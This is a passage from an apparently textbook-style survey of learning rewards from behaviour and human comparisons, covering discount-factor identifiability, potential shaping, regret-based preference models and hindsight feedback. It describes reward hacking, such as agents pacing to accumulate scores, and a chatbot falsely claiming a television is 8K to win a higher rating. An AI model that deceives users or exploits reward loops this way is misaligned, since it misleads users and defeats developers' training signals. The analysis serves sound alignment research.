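Suppose a person can take a course that costs her 10 points of effort now and earns her a certificate five steps later. She usually doesn't take it. She may be impatient, or she may not care much about the certificate. If her gamma is 0.9 and the certificate is worth 15 points to her, its value now is 8.86. If her gamma is 0.99 and the certificate is worth 9.31, its value now is almost the same. With λ = 1, she takes the course about 24 percent of the time in both cases. Watching her make the same decision a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but it wouldn't show which combination of gamma and certificate value is hers. This problem is called partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

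The same thing happens in larger problems. Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals only the differences between the Q-values of the actions in each state. A researcher can pick any gamma and any Q-values with the right differences, write V(s) for the highest Q-value in state s, and set

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) - gamma·(expected V of the next state).

This reward function reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. So every gamma fits perfectly, each with its own reward functions.

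Economists face this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions such as when to retire or replace a machine. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that if a researcher knows the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on people's choices, and the utility of one reference action in every state, the data determine all the other utilities. If she doesn't know the discount factor, she needs extra variation in the data.

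The variation has to change the delay but not the reward. For example, a second college might offer the same certificate for the same effort after only two steps.

| Explanation | Takes the five-step course | Takes the two-step course |
|---|---|---|
| gamma = 0.9, certificate worth 15 | 24% | 90% |
| gamma = 0.99, certificate worth 9.31 | 24% | 29% |

The certificate's present value at the slower college, divided by its present value at the faster one, is gamma^3, so the two choice rates together determine gamma and then the value of the certificate. The calculation relies on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects an action's later consequences but not its immediate reward. If the faster course is also more tiring, she will take it less often than she otherwise would, and will look more patient than she is.

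Magnac and Thesmar's exclusion restriction is hard to check because it applies to a mixture of an action's immediate reward and what the reference action would be worth at the next step. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) replaced it with a restriction on immediate rewards alone, which is easier to defend in real applications, but more than one gamma may then fit a person's choices. Suppose two offers have the same immediate reward, but one also gives 10 points at the next step and takes away 8 at the step after. If a person's choices show that this difference is worth 3 points to her now, then 10·gamma - 8·gamma^2 = 3, which holds for both gamma = 0.5 and gamma = 0.75. Her choices about another offer with a single delayed reward would show which is right.

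### Why a small error in gamma can matter

Even when a researcher knows gamma, some ambiguity remains. Give every state s a number Phi(s), its potential, and let the potential be zero wherever the task ends. Potential shaping adds gamma·Phi(next state) - Phi(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole course of events s0, s1, s2, …, the additions to the return are

[gamma·Phi(s1) - Phi(s0)] + gamma·[gamma·Phi(s2) - Phi(s1)] + gamma^2·[gamma·Phi(s3) - Phi(s2)] + …

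Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only -Phi(s0). Every policy's return from s0 therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. We cannot infer Phi from behaviour at this gamma, however large Phi is.

The cancellation fails if a developer learns the reward function at gamma1 and the system then plans with gamma2. The addition for each step can be rewritten as

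gamma1·Phi(next state) - Phi(current state) = [gamma2·Phi(next state) - Phi(current state)] + (gamma1 - gamma2)·Phi(next state).

The part in brackets is ordinary potential shaping at gamma2 and does no harm. The remaining term, (gamma1 - gamma2)·Phi(next state), is an unintended bonus for entering states with a high potential. Because Phi can be arbitrarily large, this bonus can outweigh the real rewards even when the discount factors differ only slightly.

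Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with a three-state task in which an agent can go straight from the start to the finish or pass through a middle state. Suppose that going straight gives a reward of 10, while the detour gives 0 on its first step and 5 on its second. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 goes straight. Giving the middle state a potential of x adds 0.99·x to the detour's first reward and subtracts x from its second.

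| Potential x | Detour's two rewards | Value of detour at gamma = 0.99 | Value of detour at gamma = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, then 5 | 4.95 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 99, then -95 | 4.95 | 5.90 |
| 1,000 | 990, then -995 | 4.95 | 14.90 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, all three reward functions explain her behaviour equally well. If the system uses 0.98, the third makes the detour look better than going straight. If it uses 0.989, any x above about 5,055 would also make the detour look better.

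In a task that never ends, a policy that stays in a state with potential Phi collects a leftover reward of (gamma1 - gamma2)·Phi at every step, which is worth (gamma1 - gamma2)·Phi/(1 - gamma2) in total. If a developer learns the reward at gamma1 = 0.9 and plans at gamma2 = 0.99, the total is a penalty of nine times Phi for staying in a state that the person may like.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Their theorem covers any behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping, meaning that such shaping of the reward doesn't change its predicted behaviour. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational models both qualify. If such a model assumes a discount factor of gamma1 and the person uses a different one, gamma2, the learned reward function isn't guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, however close gamma1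 and gamma2 are.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions in a way that ignores changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as doubling every reward. For each reward function, they find all the reward functions that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. They take the one with the smallest sum of squares and rescale it to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between the results. It is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so the theorem means that the worst case is about as bad as picking a reward function blindly.

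The distance also limits the harm from using the learned reward. If the system switches to a policy whose return under the learned reward is at least as high, the true return falls by at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. The three-state task at gamma = 0.98 involves only one choice, so the distance from the unshaped reward is 0 until x reaches 510 and 1 after that.

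Other mistakes in the behavioural model can be harmless. Assuming the wrong λ multiplies all the learned rewards by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a wrong model of how actions lead to new states is as dangerous as a wrong γ, for a similar reason.

This is a worst-case result, and proving it takes only one bad reward function that fits the data. Rewards of 990 and -995 for two consecutive steps are implausible, and most algorithms would avoid them. For example, an algorithm that chooses x to minimise the sum of the squared rewards in the three-state task will set x ≈ 2.5. The detour is then worth 4.93 at gamma = 0.98, and the system correctly goes straight. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can restore a guarantee, provided the true reward is still among them. Experimental results are also less pessimistic than the theorem.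 According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them.

A small error in gamma doesn't usually ruin a learned reward function, but it can, even when the function fits behaviour well. A developer can check for this by planning with several nearby values of gamma. If the best policy changes completely between 0.98 and 0.99, the learned reward probably contains a large potential.

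### People who discount hyperbolically

In later work, Skalse and Abate ask what we can infer about someone's rewards from their behaviour when they discount non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically. They consider Boltzmann versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies. Here f(R, d) denotes the behaviour that one of these models predicts from reward function R and discount function d, and g(R, d) denotes the behaviour predicted by the same model or another of the three.

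Suppose the person discounts with d1 and the system will plan with d2. The result that applies most widely says that, unless d1(1) = d2(1), for every reward function R1 there is another, R2, such that

f(R1, d1) = f(R2, d1), but g(R1, d2) ≠ g(R2, d2).

The person would behave identically under both reward functions, but the system would not. Unless gamma = d1(1), R2 can also be chosen so that the optimal policies under exponential discounting differ. This holds in any episodic environment (one where the task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps), as long as the person's actions can affect the chance of reaching at least one state.

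For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, d1(1) is 0.5, so 0.5 is the only exponential discount factor to which this result might not apply. A companion theorem covers that case. It shows that unless d1(t) = d2(t) for every delay up to the longest possible episode, there is some episodic environment where the same failure occurs for every R1. Here the two discount functions are equal at a delay of one step but differ at two, where the hyperbolic value is 1/3 and the exponential value is 1/4.

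The earlier gym membership example shows what this means for an assistant. A naive planner with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) and λ = 1 decides whether to join, and then whether to exercise. The table gives two explanations of her behaviour, and going home is worth 0 in both.

| | She wants to be fit | She likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | -1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | -16 | -1 |
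| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Chance that she joins | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that she exercises once she has joined | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan at gamma = 0.95 | join and exercise | join and go home |
| Best plan at gamma = 0.5 | go home without joining | join and go home |

A developer might correct the gym member's present bias by having the assistant plan at gamma = 0.95. The assistant should then encourage her to exercise if she wants to be fit, but leave her alone if she just likes being a member. It can't infer which is true from her behaviour at this gym, even if it watches her for years. Choosing gamma = 0.5, which matches her discounting over one step, doesn't help either.

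Here the competing explanation is believable, unlike the one with rewards of 990 and -995. Preferring small rewards would make the inference worse, because the sum of the squared rewards is 1,157 if she wants to be fit and 2 if she likes being a member. An algorithm with that preference would infer that she doesn't care about fitness.

Observing behaviour in a changed environment could settle the question. If the gym closed its exercise room but still sold memberships, a person who wants to be fit would join 27 percent of the time, while one who likes being a member would still join 73 percent of the time. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing in 2021 that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity, though that work assumed exponential discounting.

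The theorems for non-exponential agents cover only episodic tasks with finitely many states and actions, and they show that a misleading reward function exists, not that an algorithm will choose it. The two policies might also differ only slightly, such as by taking an action with a 51 percent chance instead of 50. The result about optimal exponential policies is more worrying because the best action changes in that case.

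### Why a shorter horizon can work better

Surprisingly, using the wrong discount factor on purpose can help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when demonstrations are scarce, a learner often imitates an expert better if it assumes a shorter horizon than the expert's own.

Their learner sees N examples of an expert's actions in particular states. The expert acts optimally for a reward function R0 and discount factor gamma0. The learner picks a discount factor g no higher than gamma0, fits a reward function that explains the examples at g, and computes the best policy for that reward function at g. Its loss is the amount by which this policy falls short of the expert's, judged by R0 and gamma0 from the worst starting state. Xu and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 - δ,

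loss ≤ [2·Rmax/(1 - g)^2]·√[(1/(2N))·log(|S|·|Π_g|/(2δ))] + Rmax·(gamma0 - g)/[(1 - gamma0)·(1 - g)].

Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_g| is the number of policies that are optimal at g for at least one allowed reward function.

The square-root term is the error from learning the reward from limited data. It rises with g partly because errors in the reward add up over a longer horizon, and partly because more policies could be optimal, which makes overfitting easier. At g = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is only one optimal policy once we fix which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. As g approaches 1, the number of potentially optimal policies can reach (|A| - 1)^(|S| - 1)·|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With nine actions and 100 states, that is about 10^91 policies.

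The other term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon. It is zero when g = gamma0. With rewards of at most 1 and gamma0 = 0.99, it is 50 at g = 0.98 and 90 at g = 0.9. Since one term rises with g and the other falls, their total may be lowest at an intermediate value of g.

The bound is best read as an explanation of the trade-off, because its values are too large to be informative. In the same example, no policy can lose more than 100 points, but with 100 states, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the data term at g = 0.99 is above 3,700 even if we count only a single policy. The proof also conflicts with the theorem. The appendix arrives at √(N/2) where the theorem has √(1/(2N)), and the appendix's version would make the data term grow with more examples. Xu and colleagues reply that large errors become less likely as N grows, but this doesn't remove the conflict, since the bound is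 meant to hold at a fixed probability.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid task, with ten random environments of each kind.

| Task | Grid | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its colour |
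| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, -1 or 0, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

Every state had nine actions, with a 10 percent chance of a random move. The researchers tested two standard algorithms. The first finds the reward by linear programming, and its expert had a gamma of 0.99. The second uses maximum entropy, and its expert had a horizon of 20 steps. The researchers counted the states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

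In all four tasks, with both algorithms and at every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's. With few examples, the number of errors usually fell at first as the horizon grew, then rose sharply.

A learner can find a good discount factor without knowing the expert's. Xu and colleagues tried 20 values between 0 and 0.99, fitted a reward at each one to 80 percent of the examples, and kept the value that best predicted the other 20 percent. The resulting policies were almost as good as those of an oracle that could check every state, and better than those learned at 0.99. This method learns the reward and the discount factor together, which makes sense when the expert's discount factor is unknown.

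The best g was high with very few examples, dropped sharply as the number of examples grew, and then climbed again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few examples, a long horizon helps the learner guess what to do in states it hasn't seen. For the maximum-entropy results, the researchers collected new demonstrations of matching length for each horizon while keeping the total number of states about the same. Shorter horizons therefore came with more demonstrations from more starting points, which may account for part of their advantage.

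### Keeping the reward and the discount factor together

These experiments don't contradict the theorem about wrong discount factors, because the learner always plans with the same g it used to fit the reward. Any potential shaping at g therefore cancels and leaves no bonus. A reward function can also do well on one paper's test and badly on the other's, because Xu and colleagues test whether the learner behaves like the expert, while Skalse and Abate test whether the learned reward ranks all policies correctly.

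For example, suppose an expert always walks straight to a goal, where the task ends. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 might explain this with a reward of 1 for every step closer to the goal and 0 for every other step. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour at that discount factor because, from one step away, reaching the goal is worth 1 point, while stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.5 + 0.125 + …, or about 0.67. But if another team plans with the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth is worth about 50 points, so the agent never reaches the goal.

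A reward and discount factor that match behaviour in one environment can still mispredict it in another. A certificate worth 9.31 and gamma = 0.99 perfectly predict the person's choices about the five-step course, but they also predict that she will usually turn down the two-step course, which she would actually take 90 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues tested their policies in the environments the demonstrations came from, so their results don't show how well a learned pair would transfer to new ones.

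Tuning the horizon is therefore a good method for imitation, where only the behaviour matters. An assistant that needs to know what someone wants should not treat the g that best predicts her behaviour as an estimate of her patience, or the reward fitted at that g as an estimate of what she wants.

### Modelling the bias explicitly

Another approach is to build people's biases into the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Their program simulates how a person with given preferences and biases would plan, compares the simulated choices with the observed ones, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination of preferences and biases.

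In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person is choosing where to eat in a town with a vegetarian café and two donut shops. She sets off towards the café, passes close to a donut shop, and goes in. Under a model that assumes optimal planning, this is evidence that she prefers donuts. But the other donut shop was nearer to where she started, so someone who wanted donuts from the start would have gone there. The model with hyperbolic discounting can explain the whole route as that of someone who preferred the café, failed to foresee the temptation, and gave in when the donuts were close. A sophisticated planner with the same preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and the model can recover her preference for the café from the detour. Evans and colleagues also showed such behaviour to human subjects, who likewise explained it by temptation and other systematic departures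 from optimal planning.

The method worked here because the town's layout provided the necessary variation. When behaviour is less informative, adding biases to the model mainly increases the number of explanations that fit. Suppose someone joins the gym and goes home, and a program compares four possible explanations, each with λ = 1 and the rewards from the earlier table.

| Explanation | Probability of joining and going home |
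|---|---|
| Wants to be fit, exponential with gamma = 0.95 | 0.000004 |
| Wants to be fit, hyperbolic and naive | 0.53 |
| Wants to be fit, hyperbolic and sophisticated | 0.20 |
| Likes being a member, exponential with gamma = 0.95 | 0.53 |

A program that models only exponential discounting would infer with near certainty that she likes being a member. Once it allows for naive planning, it can't distinguish between the two explanations from her behaviour, and its conclusion depends on the prior probability it assigned to each. That is an improvement, because uncertainty replaces a confident error, but the program still can't determine what she wants.

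Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a program can't learn both a person's biases and her rewards from her behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. As Skalse and Abate describe the result, some degenerate explanations will always fit the data and be just as simple. For example, a program could decide that the person cares only about the present moment and gets a reward for whatever she does. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

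Some information must therefore come from outside the behaviour. A developer can estimate someone's biases in situations where her goal is obvious, such as paying a bill before a late fee applies, and then assume that she has similar biases elsewhere. That assumption is questionable because measured discount rates differ between money and effort. A safer approach is for the assistant to consider every plausible combination of rewards and biases, and to act on its own only when they all favour the same action. In the gym example they favour different actions, so the assistant should ask her whether she wants to get fitter.

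## Learning rewards from comparisons of behaviour

Developers can show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching what she does. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). It works like the reward modelling described earlier for language models, except that raters compare short clips of an agent acting instead of written responses.

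To fit the rewards, developers need a preference model, which is a formula for the probability of each choice. The usual one applies the Bradley–Terry formula to sums of rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A,0) + gamma·r(A,1) + gamma^2·r(A,2) + …] - [r(B,0) + gamma·r(B,1) + gamma^2·r(B,2) + …])

Here r(A,t) is the reward at step t of clip A, counting from the start of the clip, and σ is the logistic function. Each bracket is a partial return, the return from only the steps in the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives this general version in an appendix but mostly sets gamma to 1. Knox and colleagues suspect that developers should use the rater's own discount factor both to fit the rewards and to train on them, but they call this advice speculative.

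### What comparisons can reveal about patience

Suppose a robot delivers a small parcel worth 1 unit at the first step of clip A, and a large parcel worth 1.3 units at the sixth step of clip B. It does nothing else in either clip. If raters choose each clip half the time, the partial returns must be equal, so 1 = 1.3·gamma^5 and gamma = (1/1.3)^(1/5), or about 0.95.

The developers don't know the values 1 and 1.3 in advance, but they can estimate them from clips without a delay.

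| Comparison | Share choosing the first clip |
|---|---|
| Small parcel now, or nothing | 73% |
| Large parcel now, or nothing | 79% |
| Small parcel now, or large parcel in five steps | 50% |

The developers can work out the values of the parcels from the first two rows, since σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(1.3) = 0.79, and then gamma from the third. If they had fixed gamma at 1 and shown the large parcel only at the end of a clip, they would have concluded that this parcel was worth 1.

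The calculation's main assumption is that an event has the same reward whenever it occurs. If the large parcel is a hot meal that cools on the way, it might be worth only 1 unit after five steps, and raters who don't discount would give the same answers. The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes exactly as the logistic formula describes and ignore everything outside the clip.

Under this model, we can't infer gamma from comparisons of one-step clips. Each clip's only reward has a weight of gamma^0 = 1, so every discount factor fits the comparisons equally well. Knox and colleagues point out that this applies to fine-tuning language models, the best-known use of the method, where each "clip" is a single response.

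### Clips that end before the payoff

Suppose one clip shows the person from the gym example joining (-1) and exercising (-16) but ends before the benefits (30) arrive. Its undiscounted partial return is -17. Another clip shows her going home and staying there, for a partial return of 0. Under the standard model, raters will almost always prefer the second clip, even though the plan begun in the first is worth 13 when completed.

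A rater who knows that the benefits are coming will probably prefer the first clip. The algorithm then has to fit rewards to her choice using only the steps in the clip, so it may assign a high reward to exercising itself.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car narrowly avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first.

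In simulations with clips of one to 20 steps, Knox and colleagues found that the standard model learned better rewards from longer clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories, which leaves no payoff out. But one answer about a long trajectory doesn't show which of its many steps made it better, so credit is harder to assign.

### The regret model

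Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Write V(s) for the return from state s if the agent acts optimally from there on. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip with n steps is

regret = V(first state) - [partial return + gamma^n·V(last state)].

The preference model is then P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B - regret of A).

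With gamma = 1, the person at the start of the gym example can get 13 points. At the end of the clip where she joins and exercises, she has -17 points but 30 still to come, so the clip's regret is 13 - (-17 + 30) = 0. The clip where she goes home has a regret of 13. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the first clip.

Regret depends on gamma even when a clip has one step. With gamma = 0.95, joining has no regret and going home has a regret of 10.9. With gamma = 0.5, it isn't worth exercising, so joining has a regret of 1 and going home has none. Knox and colleagues prove that if a rater follows the regret model, unlimited comparisons determine a reward function and discount factor with the same optimal policies as the rater's own. The learned gamma may differ from the rater's, and in a new environment the learned pair could lead to different behaviour from the rater's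 own pair.

The partial-return model lacks even this guarantee. One reason is that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount. The predicted choices therefore stay the same, even though the best policy may change. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there, but if it gains 1 point per step instead, it will avoid the goal forever.

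Another reason is luck. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or -10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. A rater who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. She would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worse than the safe option on average. The regret model compares each action's expected value with that of the best action, so a rater who follows it prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the gamble loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

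The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand well. It also requires the algorithm to find the best policy for each reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate this by preparing a set of policies (70 in their main task) and calculating each policy's total for every part of the reward, such as coins or road costs. For a new reward function, the algorithm only has to reweight those totals and choose the policy with the highest value.

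### Testing the two models on people

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin was worth $1 and a roadblock cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the task. After learning these rules and driving the van themselves, the subjects compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. The researchers dropped 58 people for poor answers on a comprehension test and 35 more for preferring to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 made 1,812 comparisons.

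The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check how well each model predicted the answers. They measured this by the average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer.

| Preference model | Average loss | Equivalent probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
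| Separate weights for start, visible rewards and end | 0.55 | 58% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts people's answers very well. (Subjects could also answer "same", and no model can beat a coin flip on those answers.) In the last row, the weights on the parts of the regret formula are fitted to the data. Relative to a weight of 1 on the visible rewards, the value of the final position has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position has a weight of -0.53. Under the regret model these would be 1 and -1, and under the partial-return model both would be 0. So the subjects gave the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards along the way, but they adjusted for the value of its starting position only about half as much as the regret model implies.

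Both models led to nearly optimal driving with all 1,812 answers, but the regret model did so more often with only about 18 to 90. The partial-return model also needed clips in which the task ended early, which the researchers collected in a second round. Without them, it scored -12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, while the regret model scored 0.999. The early endings help because the reward after the end is fixed at zero, so the algorithm can no longer add a constant to the reward at every step without affecting its predictions.

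This is good evidence that raters look beyond the end of a clip. The size of the difference between the models is less informative, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. Unlike raters of real AI systems, the subjects also knew the exact value of every event.

### Peaks and endings

Raters may also remember some parts of a clip better than others. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) describes evidence for the rule from areas such as painful medical procedures and satisfaction with material goods. Suppose one clip has rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has 0, 0, 2 and 6. The first has the higher sum, 12 against 8. But the average of the peak and the end is 3 for the first clip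 and 6 for the second, so a rater who follows the rule prefers the second.

The evidence that this happens with clips of agents is indirect. *PREFAB* (2026), on people labelling their own emotions, cites a finding that the rule strongly affects labels given afterwards. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) argues that raters who watch a clip may give too much weight to its later and more intense parts, but doesn't measure this. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to when people step in to correct an agent, proposing that the perceived value of the behaviour peaks and then falls until the person intervenes. The high weight on the final position in the delivery experiment isn't evidence for the rule, since it reflects what the van could still earn from there.

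If the effect is real, it would distort estimates of patience. Suppose raters discount by 0.95 per step but give the last step of a six-step clip 1.3 times its proper weight because they remember it best. The discounting and the extra weight nearly cancel, since 1.3·0.95^5 ≈ 1.01, so the raters would appear not to discount at all in comparisons between the first and last steps. Developers could check for the effect by showing some raters the whole path in a single picture and others a video.

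### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers still fit the partial-return model. If raters actually judge clips by regret, the fitted numbers aren't rewards. They are advantages, where the advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best available action. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The gym example with gamma = 1 shows the difference:

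| Step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Join | -1 | 0 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | -13 |
| Exercise | -16 | 0 |
| Leave without exercising | 0 | -14 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |

The advantages already account for delayed rewards. Exercising scores 0 because its later benefits make it the best choice. An agent can therefore act well by taking the action with the highest score, without planning ahead.

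*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if developers treat these scores as rewards and add them up over time anyway. It proves that this does no harm when the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The best total from any state is then also 0, so adding future scores doesn't change which action is best, whatever the discount factor. The scores are the true rewards after potential shaping with V as the potential, and in simulations agents learned faster from them than from the true rewards themselves.

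But this also means that the developers can't later change the patience learned from the rater. Suppose she discounts with gamma = 0.5. Joining and exercising each have an advantage of -1, while going home has an advantage of 0. If the developers want a more patient assistant and plan with gamma = 0.95, joining and exercising scores -1 - 0.95 = -1.95, so the assistant still goes home. With the true rewards, the same change would have made it join and exercise. Advantages also depend on the environment. If the gym closed its exercise room, joining would become a waste of money, but its learned score would still be 0.

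Because learned scores are only approximate, adding them up can count the future twice. Suppose an agent in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. Without discounting, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of -2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the algorithm might learn 1.5 and -0.5 instead. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still walks straight to the goal, but one that maximises the sum of the scores can do better by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back, gaining 1 point each time. If future scores are discounted by a factor of gamma per step, an agent one step from the goal does better by pacing forever than by finishing whenever gamma is above about 0.76.

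If the constant is too low instead, every such loop loses points and the agent tries to end the task as soon as it can, which is harmful when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. Adding up the scores led to different performance from using them directly in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, whether the best loop gained or lost points correctly predicted which method would do better. The mistake is therefore usually harmless, but it can make the agent keep going too long or stop too soon.

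Developers can subtract the highest score in each state from every action's score there, so that the best action always scores 0. This made the two methods perform identically on 90 grids, but Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice because it can change the best policy if raters were judging visible rewards after all. Including clips that continue after the task has ended is safer, though it moves the highest scores closer to 0 but not necessarily all the way.

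The same reasoning may explain why fine-tuning language models on comparisons works so well. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of its current response and ignore later turns of the conversation, which amounts to setting gamma = 0 between turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but Knox and colleagues point out that if it is an advantage, the highest-scoring response is also the best for the whole conversation, so gamma doesn't matter.

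This explanation depends on raters correctly foreseeing how the conversation will go, since they give their ratings before they know the consequences. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a small grid whose rules they had just learned. Reusing such scores for longer tasks is also risky. If every good reply earns a positive score and the scores are added up, the system could raise its total by spreading its help over more replies, like the agent pacing in the corridor.

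### Getting raters to follow a chosen model

Developers can also try to make raters' answers fit the model they plan to use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in the delivery task. They showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret they asked which reflected better decision-making. They compared each group with a control group of similar size.

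| Method | Target model | People | Answers moved towards the target | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | partial return | 39 | yes | better |
| Displaying the quantity | regret | 43 | yes | better |
| Training | partial return | 10 | yes | worse |
| Training | regret | 10 | yes | better |
| Training, then a new task | partial return | 10 | yes | better |
| Training, then a new task | regret | 10 | no | better |
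| Changing the question | partial return | 9 | slightly | better |
| Changing the question | regret | 9 | not significantly | better |

Displaying the quantity is impractical because it requires already knowing the true rewards. Training is more realistic, but people trained to calculate regret didn't apply it in a new task with a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think they were tired, and these subjects did report more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the partial-return model. The unknown constant again seems to have caused the one case of worse learned rewards.

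In a version of the task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct attention to outcomes, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret, which measures the quality of decisions.

The results on people's answers are more convincing than those on learned rewards, which the researchers judged by looking at performance curves. Learned rewards improved in the new task even though training hadn't moved people's answers towards regret, so some of the improvements may be due to chance or to something other than the intended effect.

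Still, the wording of the question is easy to change, and developers should match it to how they will use the answers. If the system will choose the highest-scoring action, they can ask which clip shows better decisions. If they want to choose the discount factor themselves, for example to correct for present bias, they need rewards that don't already include the rater's impatience. It is then better to ask about immediate outcomes and include some clips in which the task ends early. However, none of these experiments involved discounting, so researchers still need to test whether raters can leave their own impatience out of their answers when asked.

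## Rewarding outcomes that arrive after the feedback

A rater usually judges a chatbot's answer as soon as she has read it, before she has, for example, watched the television it recommends or tried its advice for ending a quarrel. Her rating therefore includes a forecast of what will happen if someone follows the advice. The people in the delivery experiment could forecast well because they had learned the rules of the task. A chatbot user may know little beyond what the chatbot has told her, so an answer can earn a higher rating by making her too optimistic.

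No choice of discount factor corrects this. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in a shop has it. If the chatbot admits this, she buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims the cheapest one is 8K, she buys it and expects a benefit of 1 when it arrives n days later. But the television is useless to her, so she gets -1 instead.

| Chatbot's answer | Value she expects when she rates it | Value she really gets |
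|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| False | gamma^n | -gamma^n |

She rates the false answer higher at every gamma above 0 and is indifferent at gamma = 0. Her forecast has the wrong sign, and the discount factor changes only its size. Correcting for her present bias would make her favor the false answer even more.

### Showing the rater what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after the outcome. They start from U, the customer's discounted return after the conversation, and define two ways of averaging it over what might happen:

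- The *foresight value* is the average of U according to what the customer believes at the end of the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the average of U according to a separate world model, which predicts the consequences of her decision.

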